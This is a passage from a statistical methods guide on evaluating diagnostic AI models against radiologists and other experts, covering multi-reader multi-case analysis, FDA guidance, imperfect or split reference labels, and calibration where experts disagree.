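| Radiologist | AUC without AI | AUC with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| D | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| E | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.06 |
| Average | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.04 |

MS(T) is 5/2 × 0.04², or 0.004. The variance of the five gains is 0.00015, and MS(TR) is half that, or 0.000075. The jackknife gives a Cov2 of 0.0004 and a Cov3 of 0.0003. Five times their difference adds 0.0005 to the denominator, so *F* is 0.004/0.000575, or about 6.96.

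Hillis's formula gives about 235 degrees of freedom. The 95% interval is the average gain plus or minus *t* × √(2/*J* × the denominator of *F*), where *t* is about 1.97, so it runs from 0.01 to 0.07. With the original four degrees of freedom, the interval would run from −0.002 to 0.082, so the researchers could not rule out that the AI made no difference.

Treating the cases as fixed ignores the chance variation in which cases the study included. The covariances drop out, *F* rises to about 53, and the interval narrows to between 0.025 and 0.055. An ordinary paired *t*-test on the five gains gives the same result, so an analyst can easily make this mistake without noticing. The narrower interval is valid for other radiologists reading these same cases, but too narrow for a claim about new patients.

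Researchers can also treat the readers as fixed and the cases as random. The result then applies to new patients, but only when the same radiologists read the images.

### Related methods and software

For each case, the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz method of 1992 calculates a pseudovalue, which is the number of cases times the AUC for all cases, minus the number of remaining cases times the AUC without that case. It then analyses the pseudovalues as if they were independent measurements. In a fully crossed study, the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz and Obuchowski-Rockette methods are equivalent if both calculate the AUC in the same way and use the jackknife. The Obuchowski-Rockette method has a firmer theoretical basis and extends to other designs and measures.

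The FDA's free software *iMRMC* compares the AUCs of two conditions and helps researchers decide how large a study to run. It estimates Gallas's seven sources of variance directly from the ratings and can analyse split-plot studies. It is available as a desktop application and an R package.

### Entering an AI model as a reader

To compare a model with radiologists, researchers can treat the model as one fixed reader and the radiologists as a sample from a larger group. All of them read the same cases. The researchers then subtract each radiologist's AUC from the model's and analyse the differences with the single-condition version of the Obuchowski-Rockette method.

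Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.87 and the five radiologists have the same AUCs as they did without AI. The model's AUC exceeds theirs by 0.09, 0.07, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01. These differences average 0.05 and have a variance of 0.001. If the jackknife gives a covariance of 0.0005 between any two differences, the standard error is √[(0.001 + 5 × 0.0005)/5], or 0.026, and the 95% interval for the model's advantage runs from about −0.003 to 0.103.

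The study therefore hasn't shown that the model is better than radiologists in general. An analyst who ignored the variation between cases would get an interval of 0.011 to 0.089 and wrongly conclude that the model is better. If the researchers had decided in advance that a deficit of up to 0.03 was acceptable, they could still conclude that the model is not meaningfully worse, because the correct interval lies entirely above −0.03. That conclusion applies only to the version and prompt they tested, and a new version counts as a new reader.

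Running a model 20 times on 100 cases produces 20 readings of each case by one reader, not 20 readers or 2,000 cases. The repeated runs measure the model's inconsistency, which studies of radiologists rarely measure because each radiologist would have to read every case twice under the same condition. If a hospital will run the model once per patient, researchers should calculate the AUC for each run and average the AUCs. Averaging each case's ratings before calculating the AUC tests a different procedure, which may perform better.

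It is better to compare named AI models, each as a fixed reader, because a set of models is not a random sample of readers either. The models come from a few companies, may share training data and can make the same mistakes, so an average over five models is a poor guide to how a sixth would perform. For two models on the same cases, the margin of error for the difference in AUC is 1.96 × √[2(Var − Cov1)], where Var is the variance of each AUC and Cov1 is the covariance between them. If Var is 0.0009 and Cov1 is 0.0005, the margin is 0.055, so a lead of 0.03 could easily be due to chance.

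### Using the same analysis for confidence and calibration

The Obuchowski-Rockette method works with any score that researchers can calculate for each reader. To analyse confidence, they calculate the type 2 AUC for each reader under each condition, then recalculate it with each case left out in turn to estimate the covariances. If the ten AUCs in the worked example were type 2 AUCs with the same covariances, the interval would be the same.

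One reader can get a case right while another gets it wrong, so software that expects one correct label per case must be adapted to calculate the type 2 AUC. The type 2 AUC can also depend on very few mistakes. If a reader gets only five cases wrong, each one makes up a fifth of the wrong answers. Before relying on the method, researchers should simulate studies of the planned size with no true difference and check that the method reports a difference in about 5% of them.

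The Brier score (the average squared error of the stated probabilities) is the easiest calibration measure to use because each case contributes separately, although it does not measure calibration alone. Chance inflates expected calibration error when bins contain few cases, so comparisons should use the same cases and the same bins.

The instructions to readers also have to suit the measure. Gallas advises telling radiologists that their ratings are for ranking cases and are not true probabilities. This works well for an AUC, but readers need to give probabilities if the study also tests calibration.

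### Common faults in published studies

After their difficulties with the bowel scans, several of the same researchers reviewed how others had handled such studies. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve* (Dendumrongsup, Plumb and colleagues, 2014) covers 51 studies, published mainly between 2010 and 2013, with a median of six readers per study.

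Only six studies reported training readers to use the rating scale, and only three described how the ratings were distributed. Twenty-one showed no ROC curve. Of the 30 that did, only four showed the data points behind it, and in two of those, a large part of the curve had no data points. The other papers did not show how much of the AUC came from ratings and how much from curve fitting.

Thirteen studies reported no results for individual readers, so one unusual radiologist could have produced the average gain. Seventeen had no interval between readings of the same case, although some may have used a sequential design on purpose.

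Researchers in 16 studies presented a non-significant difference as evidence that two methods were equivalent. The MRI study that Hillis and Schartz used for planning shows why this is wrong. The difference was not significant, but its 95% interval ran from just below zero to 0.088, so the two kinds of scan could have been equally good, or one could have been much better. To show that a new method is no worse, researchers need to set an acceptable margin before the study and show that the interval stays within it.

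Dendumrongsup and colleagues found the studies by looking for those that cited papers on statistical methods, so the typical study of that period may have been worse. Their counts don't show how common these faults are today. Some recent studies follow the recommended methods. For example, *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* treated readers and cases as random. *Evaluating artificial intelligence-generated synthesized mammography as a standalone alternative to digital mammography* had 12 readers interpret 100 cases twice, at least four weeks apart.

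### What the FDA and reporting guidelines ask for

The FDA's current final guidance on software that marks suspicious areas on scans dates from September 2022. It isn't binding and doesn't cover software that only diagnoses or sorts cases by urgency. However, binding US regulations require makers of several kinds of detection software to show that their software improves readers' performance.

The guidance recommends that manufacturers do the following:

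- fix the hypotheses, measures, scoring rules and criteria for success before the study
- justify the number of readers and cases, and choose readers who resemble the intended users
- use cases that played no part in developing the software
- report a measure based on the ROC curve, along with sensitivity and specificity
- give confidence intervals that account for variation among readers and cases and, where appropriate, in the reference standard

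The standard Obuchowski-Rockette analysis accounts for variation among readers and cases but assumes the reference standard is certain, so a study whose expert panel is divided needs an additional method.

The FDA also discourages developers from testing successive versions on the same cases, because the software can gradually become tuned to them. If they reuse cases, it recommends drawing them at random from a growing collection, limiting how often each one appears, and withholding the detailed results from the people building the software. The same precautions make sense for a hospital that tests every new version of a language model.

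The guidance does not call for a calibration test, so a manufacturer could follow it fully without showing that the AI is right in about 90% of the cases where it displays "90%".

In April 2026, the FDA refused to exempt certain radiology AI products from review before sale, citing variable performance and the limits of monitoring after sale (Becker's Hospital Review, *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*). The rules are less settled for medical devices that use generative AI. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for comments on how to evaluate these devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

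Reporting guidelines concern what researchers disclose, not how well they designed the study. STARD-AI, published in 2025, extends an established checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy. It covers where the data came from and how researchers divided it, which AI system they tested and how, and whether performance might differ between groups of patients. CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging updated in 2024, also covers how researchers obtained the reference standard, how much annotators varied, how uncertain the results are and which cases the model got wrong.

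A study of a model's confidence should also report the prompt and settings chosen after the pilot, the distribution of ratings, the number of contested cases, and how it selected those cases. Publishing the individual ratings would let other researchers recalculate the results with a different measure or expert panel.

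## Scoring a model when the experts disagree

An ordinary MRMC analysis treats every reference label as correct. When the labels come from a split panel, some are wrong, and others depend on who happened to vote. These errors can make a model look better or worse than it is, depending on whether it makes the same mistakes as the panel.

### How wrong labels lower the AUC

Suppose that 90% of the cases a panel labels positive really are positive, 90% of those it labels negative really are negative, and its mistakes are unrelated to a model's ratings. The model has an AUC of 0.95 against the truth, so it rates a random positive case above a random negative one 95% of the time. The analyst doesn't know the truth and draws the pairs according to the panel's labels, so each pair is one of four kinds, depending on which of its two labels are correct.

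| Pair | How often the analyst draws it | Chance that the case labelled positive gets the higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels are right | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Both cases are really positive | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Both cases are really negative | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Both labels are wrong | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.05 |

Multiplying across each row and adding up gives an apparent AUC of 0.86. If *a* is the share of positive labels that are right and *b* is the share of negative labels that are right, the same sum simplifies to

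apparent AUC = 0.5 + (true AUC − 0.5)(*a* + *b* − 1)

Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, prove an equivalent result for training models on mislabelled data.

With these labels, even a perfect model would have an AUC of only 0.90. Differences between models also shrink, so true AUCs of 0.95 and 0.90 appear as 0.86 and 0.82. The better model still scores higher on average, but a study needs more cases to detect the smaller gap.

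The shares *a* and *b* depend on how common the disease is. For a panel that catches 90% of disease and mislabels 10% of healthy patients, *a* and *b* are both 0.9 if half the cases are diseased. If only 10% are diseased, half the panel's positive labels are wrong, and the model's apparent AUC falls to 0.72. The same model and panel can therefore give quite different results in an enriched study and in a clinic.

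Wrong labels also distort measured calibration. A model that is 95% confident and right 95% of the time will match this panel on only 86% of cases (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1) if its errors are unrelated to the panel's. It will look overconfident by nine percentage points even though it is calibrated.

Researchers who know *a* and *b* can estimate the true AUC by inverting the formula. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* describes similar corrections for sensitivity and specificity, which use error rates from earlier validation studies of the reference. All these corrections assume that the panel's errors are unrelated to the model's, which is a strong assumption when both look at the same image.

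### When the model and the panel make the same mistakes

In an invented study, a panel labels 50 cases positive and 50 negative, and five labels in each group are wrong. A model rates every case the panel calls positive at 90 and every other case at 10. Its apparent AUC is 1.00, but its true AUC is 0.90 because it repeats all ten of the panel's mistakes. A model that made just as many mistakes, but unrelated to the panel's, would have the same true AUC and an apparent AUC of about 0.82. Applying the correction to the first model would move its AUC further from the true value, from 1.00 to an impossible 1.125. A corrected AUC well above 1 is a sign that the model's errors are related to the panel's or that the estimates of *a* and *b* are wrong.

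Images that AI systems misclassify are often hard for experts too. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, collected 190 magnified photographs of skin lesions that five neural networks had all misclassified, and 80 controls that all five had classified correctly. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, diagnosed them without seeing the labels. Their majority diagnosis agreed with the labels fairly well on the controls, with a kappa of 0.61, but barely better than chance on the misclassified images, with a kappa of 0.08. The dermatologists also agreed less with one another on the misclassified images (0.275, against 0.456 on the controls).

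Poor image quality explains part of this, since the dermatologists had trouble with 18 of the 270 images because of blur or other defects. Some of the labels may also be wrong, in which case the networks and the dermatologists were right to disagree with them. With eight possible diagnoses, a network and a dermatologist can also both be wrong about an image but give different answers. Errors on the same images are more of a problem on a yes-or-no question, where there is only one wrong answer.

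Dental X-rays show how large the effect could be. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviews 44 studies of AI used to detect inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root. In 34 of them, the reference was a person's reading of the same image, or the reviewers could not tell what it was. One commercial product had a sensitivity of 92.3% against people who read the same images, but 47.9% against specialists who read 3D scans without seeing the product's results. These were separate evaluations, so differences in patients or software may account for some of the gap. But we would expect a large gap if the AI and the people both miss disease that a flat X-ray doesn't show. In a study of human cadavers, a single digital X-ray revealed only 27% of the inflammation that tissue samples confirmed.

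Comparing a model with radiologists on the same labels removes some of the bias, but not always. In the simulations of *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, an imperfect reference strongly distorted the estimated difference between two tests only when one test's errors closely followed the reference's and the other's did not. A model trained on labels from the panel's hospital could gain an unfair advantage over outside radiologists in this way, as could radiologists who trained alongside the panel over the model.

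Researchers can check for shared errors by running a better test on a random sample of the cases where the model and the panel agree. If the model and the panel are each wrong on 10% of cases, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 1%. CT scans of 200 patients from the cases where they agree should then overturn about two shared answers. If the scans overturn ten, the errors are related and the simple correction is unsafe.

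### Separating the results by how far the experts agree

A simpler approach leaves the labels alone and reports the model's performance separately for unanimous and split votes. Elangovan and colleagues argue for this with a model based on a biased coin. If four out of five experts chose the majority answer, they assume that another expert has an 80% chance of choosing it too. They make three assumptions:

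- The reference is the majority vote.
- A new expert agrees with the majority as often as the panel's own members did.
- The answer on one case does not affect the answer on another.

An expert's expected accuracy is then the panel's level of agreement, *p*. On 100 cases that all split three to two, an expert should match the majority on about 60, and the chance of matching it on 80 or more is about 1 in 60,000. On 100 cases with 90% agreement, the chance of matching it on 80 or more is 99%. A low score on contested cases is therefore weak evidence about the reader's skill.

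The coin model also predicts F1, a common score that combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are correct. F1 equals twice the number of true positives, divided by that same number plus all the errors. If a share *m* of the cases is positive, the expected score is

F1 = 2*mp* / (2*mp* + 1 − *p*)

With 90% agreement on both positive and negative cases, F1 is 0.90 when 50% of cases are positive, 0.64 when 10% are, and 0.15 when 1% are. A low F1 can therefore result from a rare condition as well as from disagreement.

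Elangovan and colleagues tested these predictions on the 500 CheXpert X-rays, using the three radiologists who had not helped set the reference. When the panel was unanimous, these radiologists matched it 95% of the time on average, and their F1 was 0.89 on findings with at least 10% positive cases. (The F1 was 0.71 with four rarer findings included.) When the panel split three to two, the three radiologists' accuracy fell to 63% and their F1 to 0.55.

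The same test included GPT-5.1 and three versions of Gemini, none of which is now the newest in its line. On average, the models' F1 scores were well below the radiologists' on unanimous images and almost equal to them on split images. The table gives the F1 scores for three findings.

| Finding | Panel's vote | Images | Radiologists | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 3–2 | 142 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
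| Enlarged heart | 5–0 | 162 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Enlarged heart | All | 500 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Lung opacity | 3–2 | 106 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Lung opacity | 5–0 | 269 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Lung opacity | All | 500 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Support devices (tubes, pacemakers) | 3–2 | 50 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Support devices | 5–0 | 345 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Support devices | All | 500 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

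Support devices give the clearest evidence. Both models were wrong on about 28% of images that the radiologists almost always got right. Rarity doesn't explain these errors, because nearly half of the 345 unanimous images showed a support device. On the 50 split images alone, the models would appear slightly better than the radiologists.

The result for an enlarged heart is more fragile because only six of the 162 unanimous images were positive. Gemini 3 was only 0.02 behind the radiologists across all 500 images, but on the unanimous ones it scored 0.35 against their 0.70. Its scores imply that it missed two of the six positives and raised 13 false alarms, for a total of 15 errors, against about three for a typical radiologist. That is a real difference, but it looks much smaller when expressed as accuracy, 91% against 98%.

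F1 also gives inflated scores to readers who often answer "yes". A model that answered "yes" to all 50 split images of support devices would score 0.73, about the same as everyone in the table. The radiologists were still 3 to 10 percentage points more accurate than the two models on the split images for these three findings. It is therefore better to report accuracy, sensitivity and specificity for each level of agreement, with the number of positive cases, than to rely on F1 alone.

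The gap between AI and dermatologists does not always close on contested cases. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, 2024) reports how often an AI and dermatologists included the reference diagnosis among their top three guesses. In one group of patients, the AI scored 82% and the dermatologists 92% when a panel of three was unanimous, but they were about level (63% and 62%) when all three panel members disagreed. In another group, the AI trailed on both the unanimous cases (72% against 95%) and the most disputed ones (62% against 73%).

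A model's score can exceed the panel's level of agreement, though the coin model might suggest otherwise. If 60% of all radiologists would say "yes" on a case, a single radiologist will match the majority of a random panel of five about 54% of the time, while a model that always answers "yes" will match it 68% of the time. The model scores higher because it gives the most common answer every time, while individual radiologists vary, and not necessarily because it detected something in the image that they missed.

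For a second dataset, of about 200,000 mammograms, Elangovan and colleagues had no radiologists beyond those whose votes set the reference, so they drew the "human" answers at random from those votes. When the vote was unanimous, the human answer therefore always matched the reference. The AI's accuracy on these cases was 42 percentage points lower than that of the human answers, but this comparison assumes that people are never wrong on them.

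### Drawing the reference many times

Dividing cases by agreement still treats a three-to-two majority as the right answer within its group. Stutz and colleagues, whose paper appeared in *Medical Image Analysis* in 2025, instead treat the votes as a small sample of expert opinion. For a yes-or-no question, the method works like this:

1. Choose a starting assumption about the share of all experts who would say "yes". The simplest is a uniform prior, in which every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely before anyone votes.
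2. Update it with the votes. Three votes for "yes" and two for "no" make shares a little above half the most likely, but still leave a wide range.
3. Draw a share at random from that range. If it is above half, the reference for this round is "yes", and otherwise it is "no".
4. Score the model against that reference, then repeat perhaps 1,000 times and average the scores.

With a uniform prior and *k* of five panel votes for "yes", the share of all experts who would vote "yes" follows a beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and 6 − *k*. The probability that the panel's majority matches the majority of all experts is 0.98 for a 5–0 vote, 0.89 for 4–1 and 0.66 for 3–2. A model that matches the panel's majority on one case of each kind scores 100% if the panel's majority is always counted as correct, and 84%, the average of the three probabilities, if each match is weighted by its probability.

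The adjustment also distinguishes between mistakes that ordinary accuracy counts equally. A model that disagrees with the panel's majority only on the 3–2 case and one that disagrees only on the 5–0 case both get two out of three, or 67%. Their adjusted scores are 74% and 52%, respectively.

Researchers can calculate an AUC, a Brier score or a calibration error in each round. The spread of the results shows how much the score depends on which experts happened to vote. If a model looks overconfident in nearly every round, the panel's small size is unlikely to be the reason.

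Stutz and colleagues applied the method to photographs of skin problems, with 419 possible conditions. Dermatologists ranked as many diagnoses as they thought plausible, so the researchers needed a statistical model for rankings instead of votes. For at least a quarter of the cases, there was significant doubt about which condition the experts as a group considered most likely. A classifier was counted as correct if the top condition was among its three guesses, and its accuracy varied by up to four percentage points between the most and least favourable draws. Classifiers typically scored higher against one fixed label, as used in earlier work, than they did on the adjusted scores.

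In one case, six dermatologists were divided mainly between a hemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, and melanoma. Model A's three guesses included hemangioma but not melanoma, and model B's included both. Under one method of combining the dermatologists' rankings, model A's guesses included the most likely diagnosis in 70% of draws and model B's in all of them. If the fixed label had been "hemangioma", both models would have been scored as correct, even though model A left out a possible cancer.

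Combining the same rankings in another way reduced model A's 70% to 52%. The analyst also has to choose how much to trust each expert. In the example with five votes, counting every vote twice would raise the certainty of a 3–2 majority from 0.66 to 0.73. Stutz and colleagues recommend showing results for a range of trust levels, because no one knows the correct one.

The uniform prior is probably too pessimistic for chest X-rays. It implies that a new radiologist will agree with a unanimous panel of five 86% of the time, but the extra radiologists in the CheXpert study did so 95% of the time. Most images in that study are fairly clear, and researchers can account for this by estimating the prior from the votes on all the cases.

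The method also works better when experts are few than when the image itself is ambiguous. If 600 of 1,000 experts say "yes", most experts almost certainly would, so the adjusted score gives a model no credit for answering "no", even though 400 experts agree with it. Two dermatologists who reviewed the most uncertain skin cases attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images, and only a few cases to mistakes. For cases like these, Stutz and colleagues also compared each model's top two or three guesses with the experts' top two or three. The models did much worse on this test, and their ranking changed.

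### Estimating the truth from the pattern of answers

Latent-class models estimate each patient's true condition, which is called "latent" because nobody observes it directly. The model assumes that each patient either has the condition or doesn't, and that each reader has a fixed sensitivity and specificity. Fitting the model means finding the values that best explain how often each combination of readers' answers occurs.

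A yes-or-no question needs at least three readers. Three readers' answers can form eight combinations, and the frequencies of those combinations give seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the share of patients with the condition, and each reader's sensitivity and specificity. Two readers give only three independent numbers for five unknowns.

The best-known method of this kind is the one A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published in 1979. It estimates the readers' error rates and the correct answers in turn:

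1. Use the majority vote as a provisional answer for each case.
2. Estimate each reader's error rates from those answers.
3. Recalculate the chance that each case is positive, giving more weight to readers with lower error rates.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers settle.

Suppose the method estimates that reader A is right 95% of the time and readers B and C 65% of the time, and that half the patients have a fracture. If A sees a fracture and the other two do not, the odds of a fracture are (0.95/0.05) × (0.35/0.65)², or about 5.5 to 1. That is a probability of 85%, even though the majority vote is "no fracture". To score an AI model, researchers can count this case as 0.85 of a positive and 0.15 of a negative, or they can enter the AI as another reader and estimate its sensitivity and specificity directly.

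Both approaches assume conditional independence, meaning that among patients with the same true condition, one reader's mistake makes another's no more likely. This assumption is least plausible for contested images. Suppose 20 of 100 fractures are too faint to see on an X-ray, and each of three readers finds 95% of the rest. Each reader's true sensitivity is then 76%. But because all three call the 20 faint fractures normal, the method cannot distinguish those patients from healthy ones and estimates sensitivity at about 95%. It also overestimates the sensitivity of an AI that misses the same fractures, and adding more readers of the same X-rays would not correct the error.

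*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two common reasons for related errors. The tests may work in a similar way, or they may all depend on how severe the disease is. Both reasons apply to people reading the same image. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* describes newer methods that allow for such errors, some by adding terms for particular pairs of tests and others by giving each patient an unobserved level of difficulty. The analyst still has to decide which errors might be related, and the readers' answers alone may not settle it.

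In the simulations in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, estimates were biased and their margins of error too often missed the true value when errors were related but the model treated them as unrelated. The model still did much better than treating one imperfect test as infallible. The paper recommends allowing for related errors among patients with the disease even when researchers are unsure there are any, because doing so reduced precision very little. The simulations covered diagnostic tests such as blood tests, whose errors may be less closely related than those of five people looking at one picture.

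### Predicting whether the next expert will agree

If nobody can establish the truth, researchers can ask how often the model would agree with another qualified reader. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* uses the simplest approach, which is to leave out one expert at a time and compare both that expert and the model with the others. In *Discrepancy Ratio*, Daks, Lovchinsky and colleagues propose a score that adjusts a model's disagreement with experts for how much the experts disagree with one another. On two medical imaging tasks, their models did better than the best human expert by this measure.

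When a model disagrees with experts less often than they disagree with each other, the result is less impressive than it sounds, because the model can achieve it just by predicting the majority opinion. If 60% of experts would answer "yes" for an image, two random experts will disagree 48% of the time, but a model that always outputs "yes" will disagree with a random expert only 40% of the time.

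The experts in a study are also only a sample, and another group might agree with the model more or less often. Olayinka tried to allow for this in an analysis published in October 2026. It used NuCLS, a collection of breast-cancer slides on which several people had marked cell nuclei, first without AI suggestions and later with them. Five readers had examined 1,144 nuclei from five patients, and a separate AI had either detected or missed each nucleus. Olayinka asked how often a future reader with similar qualifications would give the same answer as that AI.

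The observed agreement was 54.7% in both conditions, but it depended on whether the AI detected a nucleus. The readers agreed with the AI about 86% of the time when it did and only about 20% of the time when it did not, because they usually marked the nucleus anyway.

Olayinka predicted a future reader's answers by modelling the chance that a reader marks a nucleus. This chance depended on the nucleus, the area of the slide, the reader's general tendency to mark nuclei, and the reader's reaction to that particular area and nucleus. Olayinka then simulated new readers with their own tendencies and calculated how often they would match the AI.

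| Analysis | Agreement without suggestions | Agreement with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Observed answers | 0.547 | 0.547 |
| Model fitted to the human readers only | 0.528 | 0.528 |
| Model in which some nuclei are easier for both people and the AI | 0.579 | 0.579 |
| The same model, leaving out one patient at a time | 0.499 to 0.646 | 0.506 to 0.640 |
| Human-only model, with various assumed links between people's answers and the AI's | 0.420 to 0.629 | 0.409 to 0.639 |

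The difference between the two conditions was never more than about one percentage point in either direction, but agreement could range from about 0.41 to 0.65, depending on the assumptions and the patients. The difference is much more stable because an assumption that raises agreement by five points in both conditions doesn't change the difference between them.

Olayinka also ran the two fitted models on simulated data with eight kinds of complication and found a limit to this protection. When the link between people's answers and the AI's differed between the two conditions, both models misestimated the difference by more than two percentage points, and their 95% intervals never contained the true value. The link could easily differ in practice if readers follow suggestions from an AI that resembles the one under test.

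AI suggestions may still have affected the readers, even though the difference stayed stable. Everyone worked without suggestions first, so practice could have hidden an effect, and about as many answers changed towards the AI's as away from it. Five patients are also too few to predict agreement on slides from other patients. A narrow interval from any one of these models would have hidden these uncertainties, so researchers who report agreement with a future reader should try several models and report the full range of results.

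### Choosing a method

| Method | What it estimates | What it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC correction | The AUC that correct labels would give | The share of positive and negative labels that are right | Shared errors can make the correction worse than none |
| Results by level of agreement | Performance where experts are sure and where they are not | Several independent votes per case | Some groups contain very few positive cases |
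| Repeated draws of the reference | How much the score depends on who voted | Each expert's separate answer | The result depends on the prior and on trust in the experts |
| Latent-class and Dawid-Skene models | Accuracy against the patient's unobserved condition | At least three readers or tests with unrelated errors | Shared mistakes count as correct answers |
| Agreement with a future reader | How often the next expert would give the model's answer | Readers who resemble the people who will use the model | The model and the experts can agree and both be wrong |

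Reporting results by level of expert agreement is worthwhile in any study with several votes per case. It requires no new data and exposes failures on clear images that an overall score can hide. Repeated draws suit a study with a small panel and a model that is meant to reflect expert opinion. When a model drafts answers for a pathologist to check, its agreement with a future reader is close to what the hospital wants to know, because each disagreement means extra work.

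A claim about patients needs evidence beyond votes on the same image. A latent-class model is easier to defend when it combines sources such as an X-ray reading, a blood test and the later course of the illness, because these are less likely to be wrong about the same patients. The AUC correction also needs outside evidence, such as CT scans of a random sample that includes unanimous cases, because the votes alone are not enough to estimate how many labels are wrong.

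## Testing whether a model is unsure where experts disagree

Suppose that 100 chest X-rays each split radiologists 60 to 40, and a model always gives the majority's answer with 60% confidence. The model looks 40 percentage points underconfident when scored against the majority vote, but perfectly calibrated when scored against one randomly chosen radiologist per X-ray. A second model that gave the same answers with 100% confidence would look perfect against the majority vote, even though 40% of the radiologists disagree with each answer.

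### The case against calibrating to a majority vote

In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argued that calibration error makes no sense when the majority's answer counts as correct but people have good reasons to differ. They used ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They imagined an oracle that outputs the exact share of people who chose each answer. Its top answer always matches the majority's, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence is lower wherever people disagree. On roughly 1,500 sentence pairs, the oracle had a higher calibration error than the language model RoBERTa (0.25 versus 0.14), and it could reduce that error only by misreporting how people voted.

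Temperature scaling, a common fix for poor calibration, divides a model's raw scores by a single number to make all its probabilities more or less extreme. It cut RoBERTa's calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distance between the model's probabilities and people's votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. It reduced the number of bad mismatches, but also the number of items on which the model matched the votes almost exactly.

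Baan and colleagues instead propose that distance as their main measure. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the vote shares. If people split 60 to 40 and the model gives 90% and 10%, the distance is (0.3 + 0.3)/2, or 0.3.

Comparing a model's confidence with reader agreement on each image reveals errors that an average can hide. Suppose 50 images split readers 95 to 5, another 50 split them 55 to 45, and a model gives the majority answer 75% confidence on all 100. Across the whole set, a randomly drawn reader agrees with the model 75% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence is 20 points off on every image, and because it is the same for all of them, it can't be used to identify the contested ones.

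The distance measure needs many votes to be accurate. If 60% of all radiologists would say "yes" and a model gives exactly 60%, the share of "yes" votes in a panel of five will still differ from the model's figure by 17 points on average. With 100 votes, the average difference is about 4 points.

### Replies to the argument

In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) calculate calibration error by treating one person's answer, drawn at random for each image, as correct. They repeat this 100 times and average the results. The average describes the calibration error a user would see when comparing the model with a single colleague.

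In an artificial example, temperature scaling with majority labels, the usual target, reduced the error against the majority from 3.25% to 1.11% but raised the error against randomly drawn annotators from 6.26% to 9.64%. On CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs with about 50 labels each, scaling with majority labels left one classifier with an error of 4.29% against random annotators. Scaling with all the votes reduced it to 1.51%, and scaling with one randomly chosen vote per image did about as well, at 1.53%. A single vote per image works because, across many images, single votes contain the minority answer about as often as full panels do.

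A hospital could therefore recalibrate a model fairly cheaply by having a randomly assigned radiologist read each image once. But it would still need several votes per image to find out whether the model is less sure on the contested ones. The skin-disease results in the same paper can't show this either. Tao and colleagues had no real votes for those photographs, so they simulated them from a table of how often dermatologists confuse one diagnosis with another, which gave a textbook melanoma and a borderline one the same chance of a dissenting vote.

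Both papers treat disagreement mainly as a property of the task. That is reasonable when people judge what a sentence means, because only their judgments can settle the question. But in radiology, a CT scan may show that the 40% of readers in the minority were right, so a rating that matches the votes can still be wrong about the patient.

Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) argue in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* that a single number cannot express both how people would vote and how likely the model is to be wrong. If a model gives every answer the same probability, people may be equally likely to choose each answer, or the model's prediction may be unreliable. They recommend using the model's probabilities for the spread of human answers and a separate method for the chance that the model is wrong. In a reader study, the simplest version is to ask two questions: "What is the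 chance that this patient's heart is enlarged?" and "Of 100 radiologists, how many would say that it is?"

### Comparing a model's uncertainty with the split among people

To test whether a model is less sure on contested images, researchers can do the following:

1. Collect at least five independent answers per image from people who have not seen the model's output.
2. Calculate the entropy of the votes and divide it by its largest possible value, so that it runs from 0 to 1. For a yes-or-no question, a 5–0 vote gives 0, 4–1 gives 0.72 and 3–2 gives 0.97.
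3. Calculate the model's uncertainty on the same image. This can be the entropy of its class probabilities or of its answers over repeated runs. If the model only states its confidence, subtract that from 100%.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the two. It is 1 if the model's uncertainty puts the images in the same order as human disagreement does, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.
5. Count the images in each of four groups: people and models both agree, only the people disagree, only the models disagree, or both disagree.

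Small panels also limit the correlation between a model's uncertainty and readers' disagreement. Researchers with ten readers can divide them into two groups of five and correlate one group's entropy with the other's. If that correlation is 0.5, a model whose uncertainty has a correlation of 0.4 with one group's entropy predicts that group's disagreement nearly as well as another five readers would.

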